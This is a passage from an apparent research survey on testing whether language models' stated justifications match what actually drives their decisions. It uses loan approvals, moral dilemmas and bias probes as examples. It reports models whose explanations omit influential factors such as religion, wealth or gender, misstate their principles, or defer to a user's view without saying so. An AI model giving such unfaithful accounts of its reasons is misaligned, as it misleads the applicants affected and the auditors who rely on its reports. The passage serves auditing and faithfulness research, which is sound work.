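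Some of the remaining mismatches occur when two attributes contribute almost equally. Freedman and Toni compared cases by the gap between the two attributes that contributed most to the option the model chose. The model named a different attribute from the regression 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, but only 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. If safety contributes 0.9 and durability 0.8, a model that names durability has made only a small mistake, but the mistake is harder to excuse when one attribute clearly contributes more than the others.

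Two control versions showed that the models weren't naming attributes at random. In these, Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border. The models named these attributes in 0.2 to 0.3% of cases, and the attributes were decisive in 1.1 to 1.6% according to the regression. The main pattern also appeared in a different task with six attributes, in which models chose a plan to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. The regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, while GPT-5-mini named the decisive attribute 64.4% of the time and Qwen3-14B 56.0%.

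### Removing the attribute

A regression might fit well and still misidentify what the model acted on, so Freedman and Toni also intervened. In three of the settings, they removed one attribute at a time from both options and asked the model again. In another version, they set the attribute to medium for both options. The most informative cases are the 314 in which the model named a different attribute from the one the regression identified.

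| Change to the options | Attribute from the regression | Attribute the model named |
|---|---|---|
| removed | 59.2% of choices changed | 36.0% of choices changed |
| set to medium for both | 59.6% of choices changed | 30.6% of choices changed |

When the two disagreed, the regression was therefore usually the better guide to what the choice depended on.

Neither column measures influence alone. Across the study, two answers to the same underlying pair disagreed about 27% of the time because of chance, the order of the attributes or the position of the options. Some of the changes after a removal would therefore have happened anyway, which makes the stated attribute look even weaker. But it may still have been a real reason, though not the strongest. If a model's justification cites safety when efficacy mattered more, an auditor should report that the justification got the relative weights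 wrong, which is a less serious fault than citing something irrelevant.

Freedman and Toni also asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, an approach they adapted from systems that build arguments with language models. These scores were more consistent between repeated runs than the direct answers, but agreed with the regression on the decisive attribute no more often (61.3%). A model's answer may therefore be wrong even if an auditor gets the same one many times.

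They conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs" in a weak sense. They follow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in its behaviour and not on what it is made of. The data fit that modest conclusion, but they come from artificial choices with labelled attributes, so the models did not have to find the considerations in a long text first.

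### Teaching models their own weights

The true weights in these experiments were unknown, so the researchers had to use regression estimates instead. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to have randomly chosen weights. They used 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and five weights between −100 and +100 for attributes such as ceiling height. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 example choices per character, and the training data did not include the weights.

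The training worked, since the weights that a regression recovered from the models' new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the recovered ones at 0.54 and 0.50. A model couldn't have got this result by guessing what most people want, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The untrained models gave weights that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01.

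Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result found for people, about 0.80. The training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models made choices using preferences they already had. There the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

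The new characters are closer to what a bank needs, since nobody will have trained the bank's model to have known weights for loans. But they are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. If a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean by inferring what a poor man would want, it can infer the weights the same way, without any access to how it made its choices. The random weights rule this out for the first 100 characters, but nothing similar rules it out for the new ones.

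Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect, because learning to choose in a certain way might also teach a model to describe itself that way. Whether or not the models introspect, an auditor needs to know how accurate their reports are for the kind of decision she is auditing. Even a correlation of 0.74 means that the stated weights account for only about 55% of the variation in the real ones.

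### Weights from written explanations

Loan applications rarely arrive as tables of attributes, and models usually explain their decisions in sentences. Matton and colleagues' faithfulness score suits this better. It is the Pearson correlation, across the considerations in a question, between two quantities:

- causal concept effect: CE = the average of *D*(*P*′ ‖ *P*) over the alternative values of a consideration;
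- explanation-implied effect: EE = the average, over all its values, of the probability that the explanation cites it as an influence.

*P* gives the probabilities of the model's answers to the original question, and *P*′ gives them after the change. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P*′(*y*) ln(*P*′(*y*)/*P*(*y*)), where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. *D* is zero if the change has no effect on the probabilities, and it grows as *P*′ moves further from *P*.

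In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman, candidate B, in 74% of 100 runs. When Matton and colleagues swapped the applicants' genders and left everything else alone, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. If the swap is the only alternative value, the causal effect of gender is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

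The explanations never cited gender, so its explanation-implied effect is 0. They cited the candidates' traits or skills in about 84% of runs.

Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. In the original version, the low-income man asks for help with measurements and the rich man checks the oven. The question is which of them is generally incompetent.

| Consideration | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
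|---|---|---|---|---|
| what the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| what they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| how wealthy they were | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and −0.50 for GPT-4o. Matton and colleagues report 0.72 and −0.34 because their statistical model also uses data from the other questions, which makes the estimates more reliable when each question has only a few considerations.

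GPT-3.5 scored well even though it almost never mentioned the men's wealth, which had three-quarters as much effect as what they were doing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.45 on the same question, although every consideration had an effect of just 0.03. A correlation depends on the pattern of the effects, not their size, so it can be high when the model leaves out an important influence and is nearly meaningless when nothing has much influence. An auditor should read the individual effects before the score.

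The individual effects also show which influences the explanations leave out. Both GPT models nearly always answered that it was undetermined which man was incompetent, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, the actions were just as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who was asking for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered the caution that developers train into models, and the explanations left this out. On a medical exam question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never cited the patient's mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32, but nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

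The three models scored between 0.56 and 0.75 on 30 questions about social bias, and between 0.30 and 0.50 on 30 medical questions. The margins of error were wide and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still current. Unlike a hint test, it measures the influence of everything the question already contains.

A causal effect differs from a weight because the divergence is never negative. It measures how much a consideration matters, but not whether it counts for or against a decision. Suppose a model writes that an applicant's recent move to a new city counts in her favour, but the move makes the model more likely to refuse her. The model still gets credit for faithfulness, because the move has an effect and the explanation cites it. A regression would reveal the mistake by giving the move a negative weight.

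### What additive models miss

Logistic regression adds up contributions, so it can represent the two aunts, but it can represent the runner in the rain only with an interaction term, an extra weight that applies when both factors are present. If heat and rain each contribute −2 to the log-odds of going for a run and their interaction contributes +5, the total is +1. Ten factors have 45 pairs, and estimating a weight for each pair requires data on many more decisions than estimating ten weights.

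Freedman and Toni tested whether interactions mattered by estimating a separate probability for each combination of attribute differences. These estimates predicted 80.6% of the choices, hardly better than the original 80.4%, so interactions may have been small in their tasks. But the check is weak because a trade-off between four attributes can take 464 forms, and many of these were rare or absent in the 400 training pairs. For those forms, the estimate relies mostly on a model that adds up contributions.

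Undercutting is a kind of interaction too. Let *M* be 1 if the applicant missed payments and 0 if not, and let *F* be 1 if the payment system was faulty. For applicants with the same income, an auditor could fit

log-odds of approval = β₀ + β₁*M* + β₂*F* + β₃*MF*.

Suppose the missed payments have a weight β₁ of −3. What the fault does depends on the other two weights.

| Role of the fault | β₂ | β₃ | Effect if payments were missed | Effect if none were missed |
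|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancels the missed payments | 0 | 3 | +3 | 0 |
| makes them less serious | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| counts in the applicant's favour | 3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |

A regression without the last term can represent only the third role. If the fault cancels the missed payments, such a regression will spread the effect over all the applications with a fault and wrongly imply that a fault helps people who never missed a payment. With the term, the auditor can distinguish the three roles, provided that her data include applications with a fault and no missed payments. She still can't prove that the cancellation is complete, because an estimate for β₃ of 2.9 with a margin of error of 0.3, for example, is consistent with both full and nearly full cancellation.

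The model by Alcaraz and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty by including undercutters and attenuators from the start, so the program has to estimate only the weights and doesn't have to discover which facts interact. A reconstructed theory is useful here because the justification includes a few specific interactions and the auditor can ignore the rest. If these interactions fit the decisions no better than plain addition does, that counts against the justification.

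Some factors are too closely correlated to separate. Suppose a steady income and many years in the same job always occur together in the applications, and together they add 4 to the log-odds of approval. The data fit equally well whether each adds 2 or the income adds 4 and the job nothing. A justification that cites only the income might then be accurate, or it might omit a factor that counted just as much, and no auditor could tell which from those decisions. Freedman and Toni avoided the problem by generating options in which the attributes varied separately. An auditor can do the same with invented applications, but some combinations are impossible. For example, an applicant aged 22 can't have spent twenty years in one job.

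Matton and colleagues' method assumes that one consideration can change while the others stay the same, and they acknowledge that it sometimes fails when considerations are correlated. If an auditor deletes an applicant's religion from a file that still mentions her work for a church, the model can infer her religion, so deleting it will seem to have little effect. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several considerations at once. But if deleting both her religion and her employer changes the decision, the auditor has to work out how much of the change was due to losing the information about her job.

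Even a precise edit to the text may change more than one thing inside the model. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to track thousands of economic features in Gemma-2-9B while it chose between investments. Instructing the model to be more risk-averse also changed many unrelated features, some by about as much as risk aversion itself. When the instruction was strong enough, the model chose the less valuable of two equally risky projects, which risk aversion can't explain. Directly increasing the feature for risk aversion had much smaller side effects and never led to that mistake. The features contributing to the model's answers also differed sharply from the reasons in its explanations. Similarly, if an auditor replaces "steady income" with "irregular income" in an application, the change may also lower the model's assessment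 of the applicant in other respects, in which case the measured weight of income will include that effect.

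## Deriving predictions from a justification and testing them

Fitting weights to a model's decisions can show how it decides, regardless of the reasons it gives. An analyst can also start from the justification and check whether the model behaves as the justification implies. She changes the facts in the reconstructed theory, works out what follows, and makes the same changes to the application. If the model decides for the reasons it states, its answers should change when the theory's conclusions change and otherwise stay the same.

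The test has five steps:

1. Reconstruct the theory, keeping every reading that the text allows.
2. Derive what each reading implies when the facts are different.
3. Write applications that differ only in those facts.
4. Give each application to the model many times, in separate conversations that leave out the original justification.
5. Compare the answers with the predictions.

The analyst should finish the first two steps before she sees any answers, so that the answers can't influence how she reads the text. She leaves out the original justification because a model given its earlier reasoning may repeat it.

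No published study appears to have used Horty's logic to test an AI system's justifications in this way. The method combines techniques that researchers have tested separately, such as editing a model's input and measuring whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers.

### Eight versions of the loan application

The theory for the original loan justification has the defaults δ₁ (steady income → approve), δ₂ (missed payments → do not approve) and δ₃ (payment fault → Out(δ₂)), with δ₁ < δ₂.

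Suppose the model actually treats a fault as a reason to approve, perhaps because its training data contain many cases of banks compensating customers for mistakes. The fault then rebuts the missed payments instead of undercutting them. To represent this, the analyst replaces δ₃ with

- δ₃*: payment fault → approve

and adds δ₂ < δ₃*. Three facts that can each be present or absent give eight applications.

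| Steady income | Missed payments | Payment fault | If the fault cancels the missed payments | If the fault is a stronger reason to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve |
| no | yes | yes | no conclusion | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | no conclusion | approve |
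| no | no | no | no conclusion | no conclusion |

The two theories give different results for the applicant with missed payments and a fault but no steady income. In the cancelling theory, nothing triggers δ₁, and δ₃ excludes δ₂. The only proper scenario contains δ₃ alone, so the extension includes the statement that δ₂ is excluded but neither approval nor refusal. In the other theory, the facts trigger both δ₂ and δ₃*. Because δ₃* is stronger, it defeats δ₂, and the result is approval.

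The two theories make different predictions only when the income is absent and the fault is present, so deleting only the fault or only the missed payments from the original application can't distinguish them. As with the cancelling and weakening theories, the analyst has to remove the income because it otherwise hides the fault's effect.

### When the theory gives no conclusion

A bank's model usually has to approve or refuse, even when the theory supports neither. One solution is to allow a third answer, that the application doesn't contain enough information. The cancelling theory then predicts this answer in three of the eight cases. But a model might rarely give it regardless of its reasons, or give it whenever an application looks unusual.

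A better solution is to compare approval rates. The application with none of the three facts provides the baseline, because the theory gives the model no reason either way. If the fault only cancels missed payments as a reason against approval, the rate should stay the same whether we add a fault alone or a fault and missed payments together. If the fault is a reason to approve, both changes should raise the rate. The model may hold missing income information against an applicant, but this shouldn't distort the comparison because that information is missing from every application compared.

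The comparison can also detect the kind of weakening that Nair and Horty describe, in which the missed payments still count but carry less weight. In that case, adding only the fault should change nothing, while adding both the fault and the missed payments should lower the approval rate.

However, if the model refuses everyone without a steady income, their approval rate is zero and can't fall, so cancelling and weakening look the same. The analyst should therefore start from an application that the model approves about half the time, for instance by reducing the loan amount requested, so that she can see the rate rise or fall.

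She should also report how many definite predictions each theory makes, because otherwise a vague justification could get a perfect score by implying almost nothing. The cancelling theory makes five and the other makes seven. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, similarly give separate figures for how often a reader makes a prediction and how accurate those predictions are.

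### Edits and repeated answers

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of tests like this on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for surprising responses to ordinary users' prompts, proposed a cause, and edited the prompt to check it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program with a function that picks a random number, and it misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code could return numbers higher than "max". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

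Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They discarded the cases in between. With 30 responses to each version, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a 50-point difference is nearly four standard errors from zero. The 15-point threshold is much less reliable, because a real effect of 20 points could easily be measured as 15.

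They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted with any small change in wording. In a loan test, the analyst can guard against effects of phrasing by writing each of the eight applications in five ways. Collecting 30 answers to each version gives 1,200 answers.

### Factors the justification leaves out

The eight applications vary only facts that the justification mentions. To look for omissions, the analyst adds a fact that no default in the theory uses, such as the applicant's religion. The added fact doesn't change which defaults are binding, so the theory predicts the same decision with or without it.

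Influences of this kind can be too small to show up in 30 answers. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for them using 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models. Another language model read a small sample of the applications and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed or reversed it, and counted the pairs in which the decision flipped. If a factor has no effect, about as many flips should go one way as the other.

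Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Gemma 3 12B and 27B approved applications with a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 points more often, an effect that testing only the usual demographic factors would have missed. Effects this small leave most decisions unchanged, so a justification that omits them may still describe nearly everything that affected the decision on a particular applicant.

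A justification can mention a factor and still be wrong about whether it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote that an applicant's demographics were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as mentioning the factor, so they don't report it as a hidden bias. In Horty's logic, the remark excludes the applicant's demographics as a reason, which implies that changing them would not change the decision. The analyst should test that claim, because a justification that mentions a factor but wrongly dismisses it may mislead the bank more than one that omits it.

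A model could also avoid omissions by repeating the whole application in its justification. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) therefore use a score that penalizes both leaving out words that mattered and mentioning words that didn't. They insert a word into a question and record whether the answer changes (*I* = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and whether the explanation mentions the word (*M* = 1 if it does, 0 if not). The score is the correlation between *M* and *I* over many questions. Mentioning every word doesn't improve a model's score, because it doesn't show which words mattered. Among the 62 models they tested, larger ones tended to score higher.

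### How well explanations predict answers

Most researchers get predictions by giving the explanation to a person or another language model, rather than by deriving them with a logic. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models and 7,000 counterfactual questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each counterfactual was a real entry in the dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, so that the combinations of facts would be realistic.

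Five other language models tried to predict each answer, first from the original question and answer alone, and then with the explanation as well. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative gain means that explanations make predictions worse.

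The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most useful for diabetes, with 43%. Mayne and colleagues call between 5% and 15% of explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates of highly misleading explanations.

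GPT-5.2 gave one of these explanations in a case where a car could go straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

The stated principle is easy to reconstruct as a default:

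- ε₁: equal numbers die either way → go straight.

Swapping the genders leaves the numbers equal, so ε₁ is still triggered. No other default opposes it, and the theory predicts going straight in both cases. To fit the answers, the analyst needs a second default that the explanation didn't include:

- ε₂: going straight kills women and swerving kills men → swerve

with ε₁ < ε₂. The model may still have followed the principle of inaction when gender didn't decide the matter. To find out, she could put four men in each group and see whether it goes straight. If it does, the principle was a genuine reason but a weaker one than the model implied. If it is as likely to swerve, the principle probably had no influence on the first decision either.

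Each model in this study answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

The size of the gain also depends on the counterfactual questions and on who makes the predictions. Hong and Roth compared several ways of changing yes-or-no questions, such as replacing "Do all birds fly?" with "Do some birds fly?" Explanations helped both people and language models predict the answers. They raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average but a stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger model predicted better without them. Hong and Roth also examined anchoring, in which a predictor repeats the model's original answer.

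A program that computes predictions from a reconstructed theory isn't subject to anchoring and can't fill gaps with its own knowledge of banking, so it is a stricter test of the text. But a correct prediction is little evidence for a justification if anyone could have guessed it, for example that a bank will refuse an applicant with missed payments and no income. The analyst should therefore ask someone to predict the answers without reading the justification, and give most weight to the cases where the theory does better.

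### What a pass or a failure shows

Failing a counterfactual test suggests that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing doesn't establish that it is faithful, as Siegel and colleagues point out. Eight applications can be approved or refused in 256 different ways, and only two of these fit the cancelling theory if the three cases without a conclusion must all have the same answer. A model is therefore unlikely to pass by luck, but it could reach the same answers by a different process, which is the more serious concern.

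Suppose a model follows a fixed checklist and approves an application exactly when there is a steady income and either no missed payments or some mention of a fault. This model passes the test, provided that it usually refuses when given no reasons. But it never treats the missed payments as a reason against approval that the fault cancels.

The analyst can respond by adding facts that should change the model's decision if the justification is true. If, according to the application, the fault occurred a year after the missed payments, the fault no longer explains them and the bank should refuse. A model following the checklist would still approve the application. If the model keeps passing as the analyst adds such complications, its behavior is harder to explain by a checklist, although no finite number of tests rules out every alternative.

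Explanations can also support good predictions because they contain general knowledge about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a predictor read a model's reasoning about one question on a passage and then predicted its answer to another question on the same passage, across 1,204 such pairs. Llama-3-8B's chains of thought raised the share of exactly right predictions by 24 percentage points for Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18 points for the answers of two other models, which had not written that reasoning.

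Mayne and colleagues found the same thing when they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's, and for each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own. The experiments measured different things, so both results may be right. Given these results, an analyst auditing a model can add a control by asking another model to justify the same decision, reconstructing a theory from that text, and running the same test. If the second theory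 predicts the first model's answers just as well, the original justification may contain only what any model would write about such a loan.

Evidence from inside the model could in principle settle the matter, but current tools offer limited help. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that read activations, and none made its predictions more accurate. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

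Redundant reasons can make a true statement about a reason fail the test. Suppose the applicant has a steady income and a wealthy guarantor, and the model cites only the income. When the analyst deletes the income, the model still approves the loan because of the guarantor. The income wasn't necessary for the approval, but it may still have influenced it. The analyst should remove the guarantor as well and then vary the income. If the income now makes a difference, the model does treat it as a reason, but the justification is incomplete because it leaves out the guarantor. The analyst still can't tell from the model's answers whether the income contributed to the original decision or would only have mattered without the guarantor.

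If the model had cited both and written that either was enough, its theory would predict approval with either one deleted. Approval after such a deletion would then confirm the theory, whereas without that statement it would look like a failed prediction.

Random variation in a model's answers limits how well any theory can predict them. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while the gain from the explanations was 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounted for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

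The analyst should also run the original application repeatedly. If the model approves it only 55% of the time, a justification that presents approval as clearly right misdescribes how the model decides. Two conflicting defaults, with neither ranked above the other, would fit better because they permit either answer, as in the Nixon diamond.

**Cancelled reasons** are a problem for tests that require every reason mentioned to make a difference. Deleting the missed payments from the original application changes nothing, because the fault has already cancelled them. A score like Siegel and colleagues' would therefore count the model's mention of them as a mistake. But the model mentioned them to set them aside, and its theory correctly predicts that deleting them will have no effect. It also predicts that they will matter once the fault is gone. The analyst should therefore judge a reason by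 its effect in all eight applications, including those in which nothing cancels it.

She still can't explain away a failure by supposing that something cancelled the reason, unless she can point to a fact that also cancels it in other applications.

**Errors in reconstruction** are the last difficulty. A wrong prediction shows that something in the theory is wrong, but the mistake may be the analyst's. She can often locate it from the pattern of answers:

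| Unexpected answer | Likely mistake in the theory |
|---|---|
| approves with income and missed payments but no fault | missed payments don't outrank income |
| refuses with income, missed payments and a fault | the fault doesn't cancel the missed payments |
| approves more often when a fault is the only fact added | the fault is itself a reason to approve |

She should then reread the text. If a different reading fits the answers, the justification may be ambiguous rather than false. But because she chose that reading after seeing the results, she still has to test it on new applications. If none of the readings she wrote down beforehand fits, and independent translators agree that no others are reasonable, she can conclude that the justification misdescribes how the model decides.

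### Training models to match their reasons

Developers can use the same comparison between reasons and answers to train a model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word into a question and reward the model for mentioning the word in its explanation if it changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the model's answer changes from Jordan being helpful to Jordan taking credit when "secretly" is added, its explanation should mention the secrecy.

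The training raised the correlation between mention and influence from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. These models learned to answer well, but still failed to mention the influential words in their explanations. An auditor who asks a model directly what influenced its decision may therefore get better information than the applicant gets from the justification.

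In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. In one test, a user asked whether eating her husband's doughnut was wrong and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion and agreed with it, but didn't write that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was probably wrong, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Training made the model's reasoning describe accurately what it was doing, though the model still deferred to the user.

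With planted hints, this method added 35 points to a combined score for detecting real influences and avoiding false alarms. On more varied changes to the questions, it improved predictions by only about 2 points. It also worked much better for hints in favour of an answer, where one model's score rose from 34% to 72%, than for hints against one, where it rose from 53% to 57%. In the lending case, missed payments are a reason against approval and the payment fault is a reason to disregard them, so training on hints may do little to improve how a model reports either reason.

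Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of edits, and the improvement carried over to planted hints and to conversations from a different source. But these models only answered yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. When trained to write open-ended explanations, the models helped weak predictors on new cases but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

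Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat such methods as part of a general programme of training models for consistency. A function φ scores a group of answers together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 otherwise, and training raises its expected value. A reconstructed theory could supply φ, which would be 0 if the model's answers to the eight loan applications matched the theory and −1 if they didn't.

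Training can make a model's justifications and decisions consistent by changing either one. The bank will want to change the decisions if the model claims to disregard religion but doesn't, and the justifications if it approves loans for good reasons that it fails to mention. Consistency isn't enough, since a model that approved everyone and gave "the applicant asked for a loan" as its reason would be consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore combine φ with an ordinary training objective that rewards good answers.

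Training that changes the model's decisions can make a justification true of future applicants, but not of an applicant the model has already refused. Training also makes the test less informative if it covers the same facts that the test uses. Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted hints and more varied questions, and Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between random words and users' opinions. A model trained to be consistent about income, missed payments and payment faults might therefore pass all eight tests and still misreport how it treats a guarantor, so the analyst needs to keep some facts out of the training and test the model on those.

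## Putting objections to a justification

An auditor can raise objections to the justification and see whether the model can answer them, instead of changing the application. She needs a standard set of objections to compare models fairly, because if she improvises she may press one model harder than another.

### Schemes and critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton sorted everyday arguments into common patterns of reasoning called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions about how arguments of that pattern tend to go wrong. In *Argumentation Schemes in AI and Law*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon trace the idea to Walton's work on fallacies. Logic textbooks traditionally treated appeals to authority as fallacious because authorities can be wrong, yet people learned most of what they know from someone they took to be an authority. In Walton's view, an expert's word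 creates a presumption that the claim is true, which lasts until there is a reason to withdraw it.

The scheme for expert opinion has two premises, that a source is an expert in a domain containing some claim and that the source asserts the claim. It concludes that the claim is plausibly true. Suppose the bank's model accepts that a payment fault occurred because an engineer reported it. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) lists six critical questions for this scheme, which are applied here to the engineer.

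| Question | Applied to the engineer | Effect of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| expertise | How much does she know about the bank's systems? | attacks a premise |
| field | Does she work on payments or on the website? | attacks a premise |
| opinion | Did she report that payments failed, or only that they might have? | attacks a premise |
| trustworthiness | Is she hiding a mistake of her own? | undercuts |
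| consistency | Do other engineers report that the system worked? | rebuts |
| backup evidence | Did she check the logs? | attacks an unstated premise |

*AI & Law, Logic and Argument Schemes* (Prakken, 2006) connects the critical questions about an argument from expert opinion to Pollock's defeaters. Conflicting testimony rebuts the argument, an answer that reveals exceptional circumstances undercuts it, and the remaining questions only check its premises. In Horty's logic, the argument scheme is a default from the expert's assertion to the claim. Evidence that the expert is dishonest excludes that default, and a colleague's contrary report triggers a default for the opposite conclusion.

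Some questions put an argument in doubt only if the person asking them produces some evidence. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, point out that this applies to questioning an expert's honesty or suggesting that other experts disagree. For the other four questions, the argument fails unless the person relying on the expert gives a satisfactory answer. An auditor who overlooked this difference would mark a model down for not proving that the engineer is honest.

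Walton's main example is a statue that the Getty Museum bought as an ancient Greek work. A geologist found that its surface had lost magnesium and argued that no forger could have made the statue, because such a loss takes centuries. A marine chemist later produced the same effect in a laboratory. Her result rebuts the claim that no forger could have made the statue, but it only undercuts the argument that the statue is ancient, because an ancient statue might have lost its magnesium too.

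Lumer objects that Walton collected his schemes from the arguments people commonly use rather than deriving them from an account of what arguments are for. The lists of questions may therefore be incomplete, so a justification could pass every question on its list and still be bad. This makes the questions better for finding faults than for certifying that there are none. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the commitments of AI agents, uses them for screening. A formal test settles a question if one exists, but most questions have none, so the auditor has to judge the answer.

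### Nine models and 200 dilemmas

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used critical questions to examine nine language models. They chose 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer, so they could not score the verdicts and scored how well each model defended its verdict instead. The procedure had four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers keep the reasoning it wrote beforehand separate from the justification it gives the reader.
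2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picks the most prominent scheme in each text, normally from a list of thirteen, and rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently score each defence.

The scoring follows the philosopher Trudy Govier's three conditions for a cogent argument. The premises must be acceptable, meaning reasonable to believe, they must be relevant to the conclusion, and together they must give adequate grounds for it. The judges applied these conditions to each answer and to the defence as a whole, giving 0 for a condition that was not met, 0.5 for one partly met and 1 for one fully met. A defence failed if it got a 0 on any condition.

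The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of 3,389 cases, and a person settled the rest. Agreement was high partly because only 18.2% of the scores were failures. Two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. The actual judges disagreed on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, and those two models accounted for two-thirds of all failures.

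| Model | Average score | Defences that failed | Same scheme in both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | not measured |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
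| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

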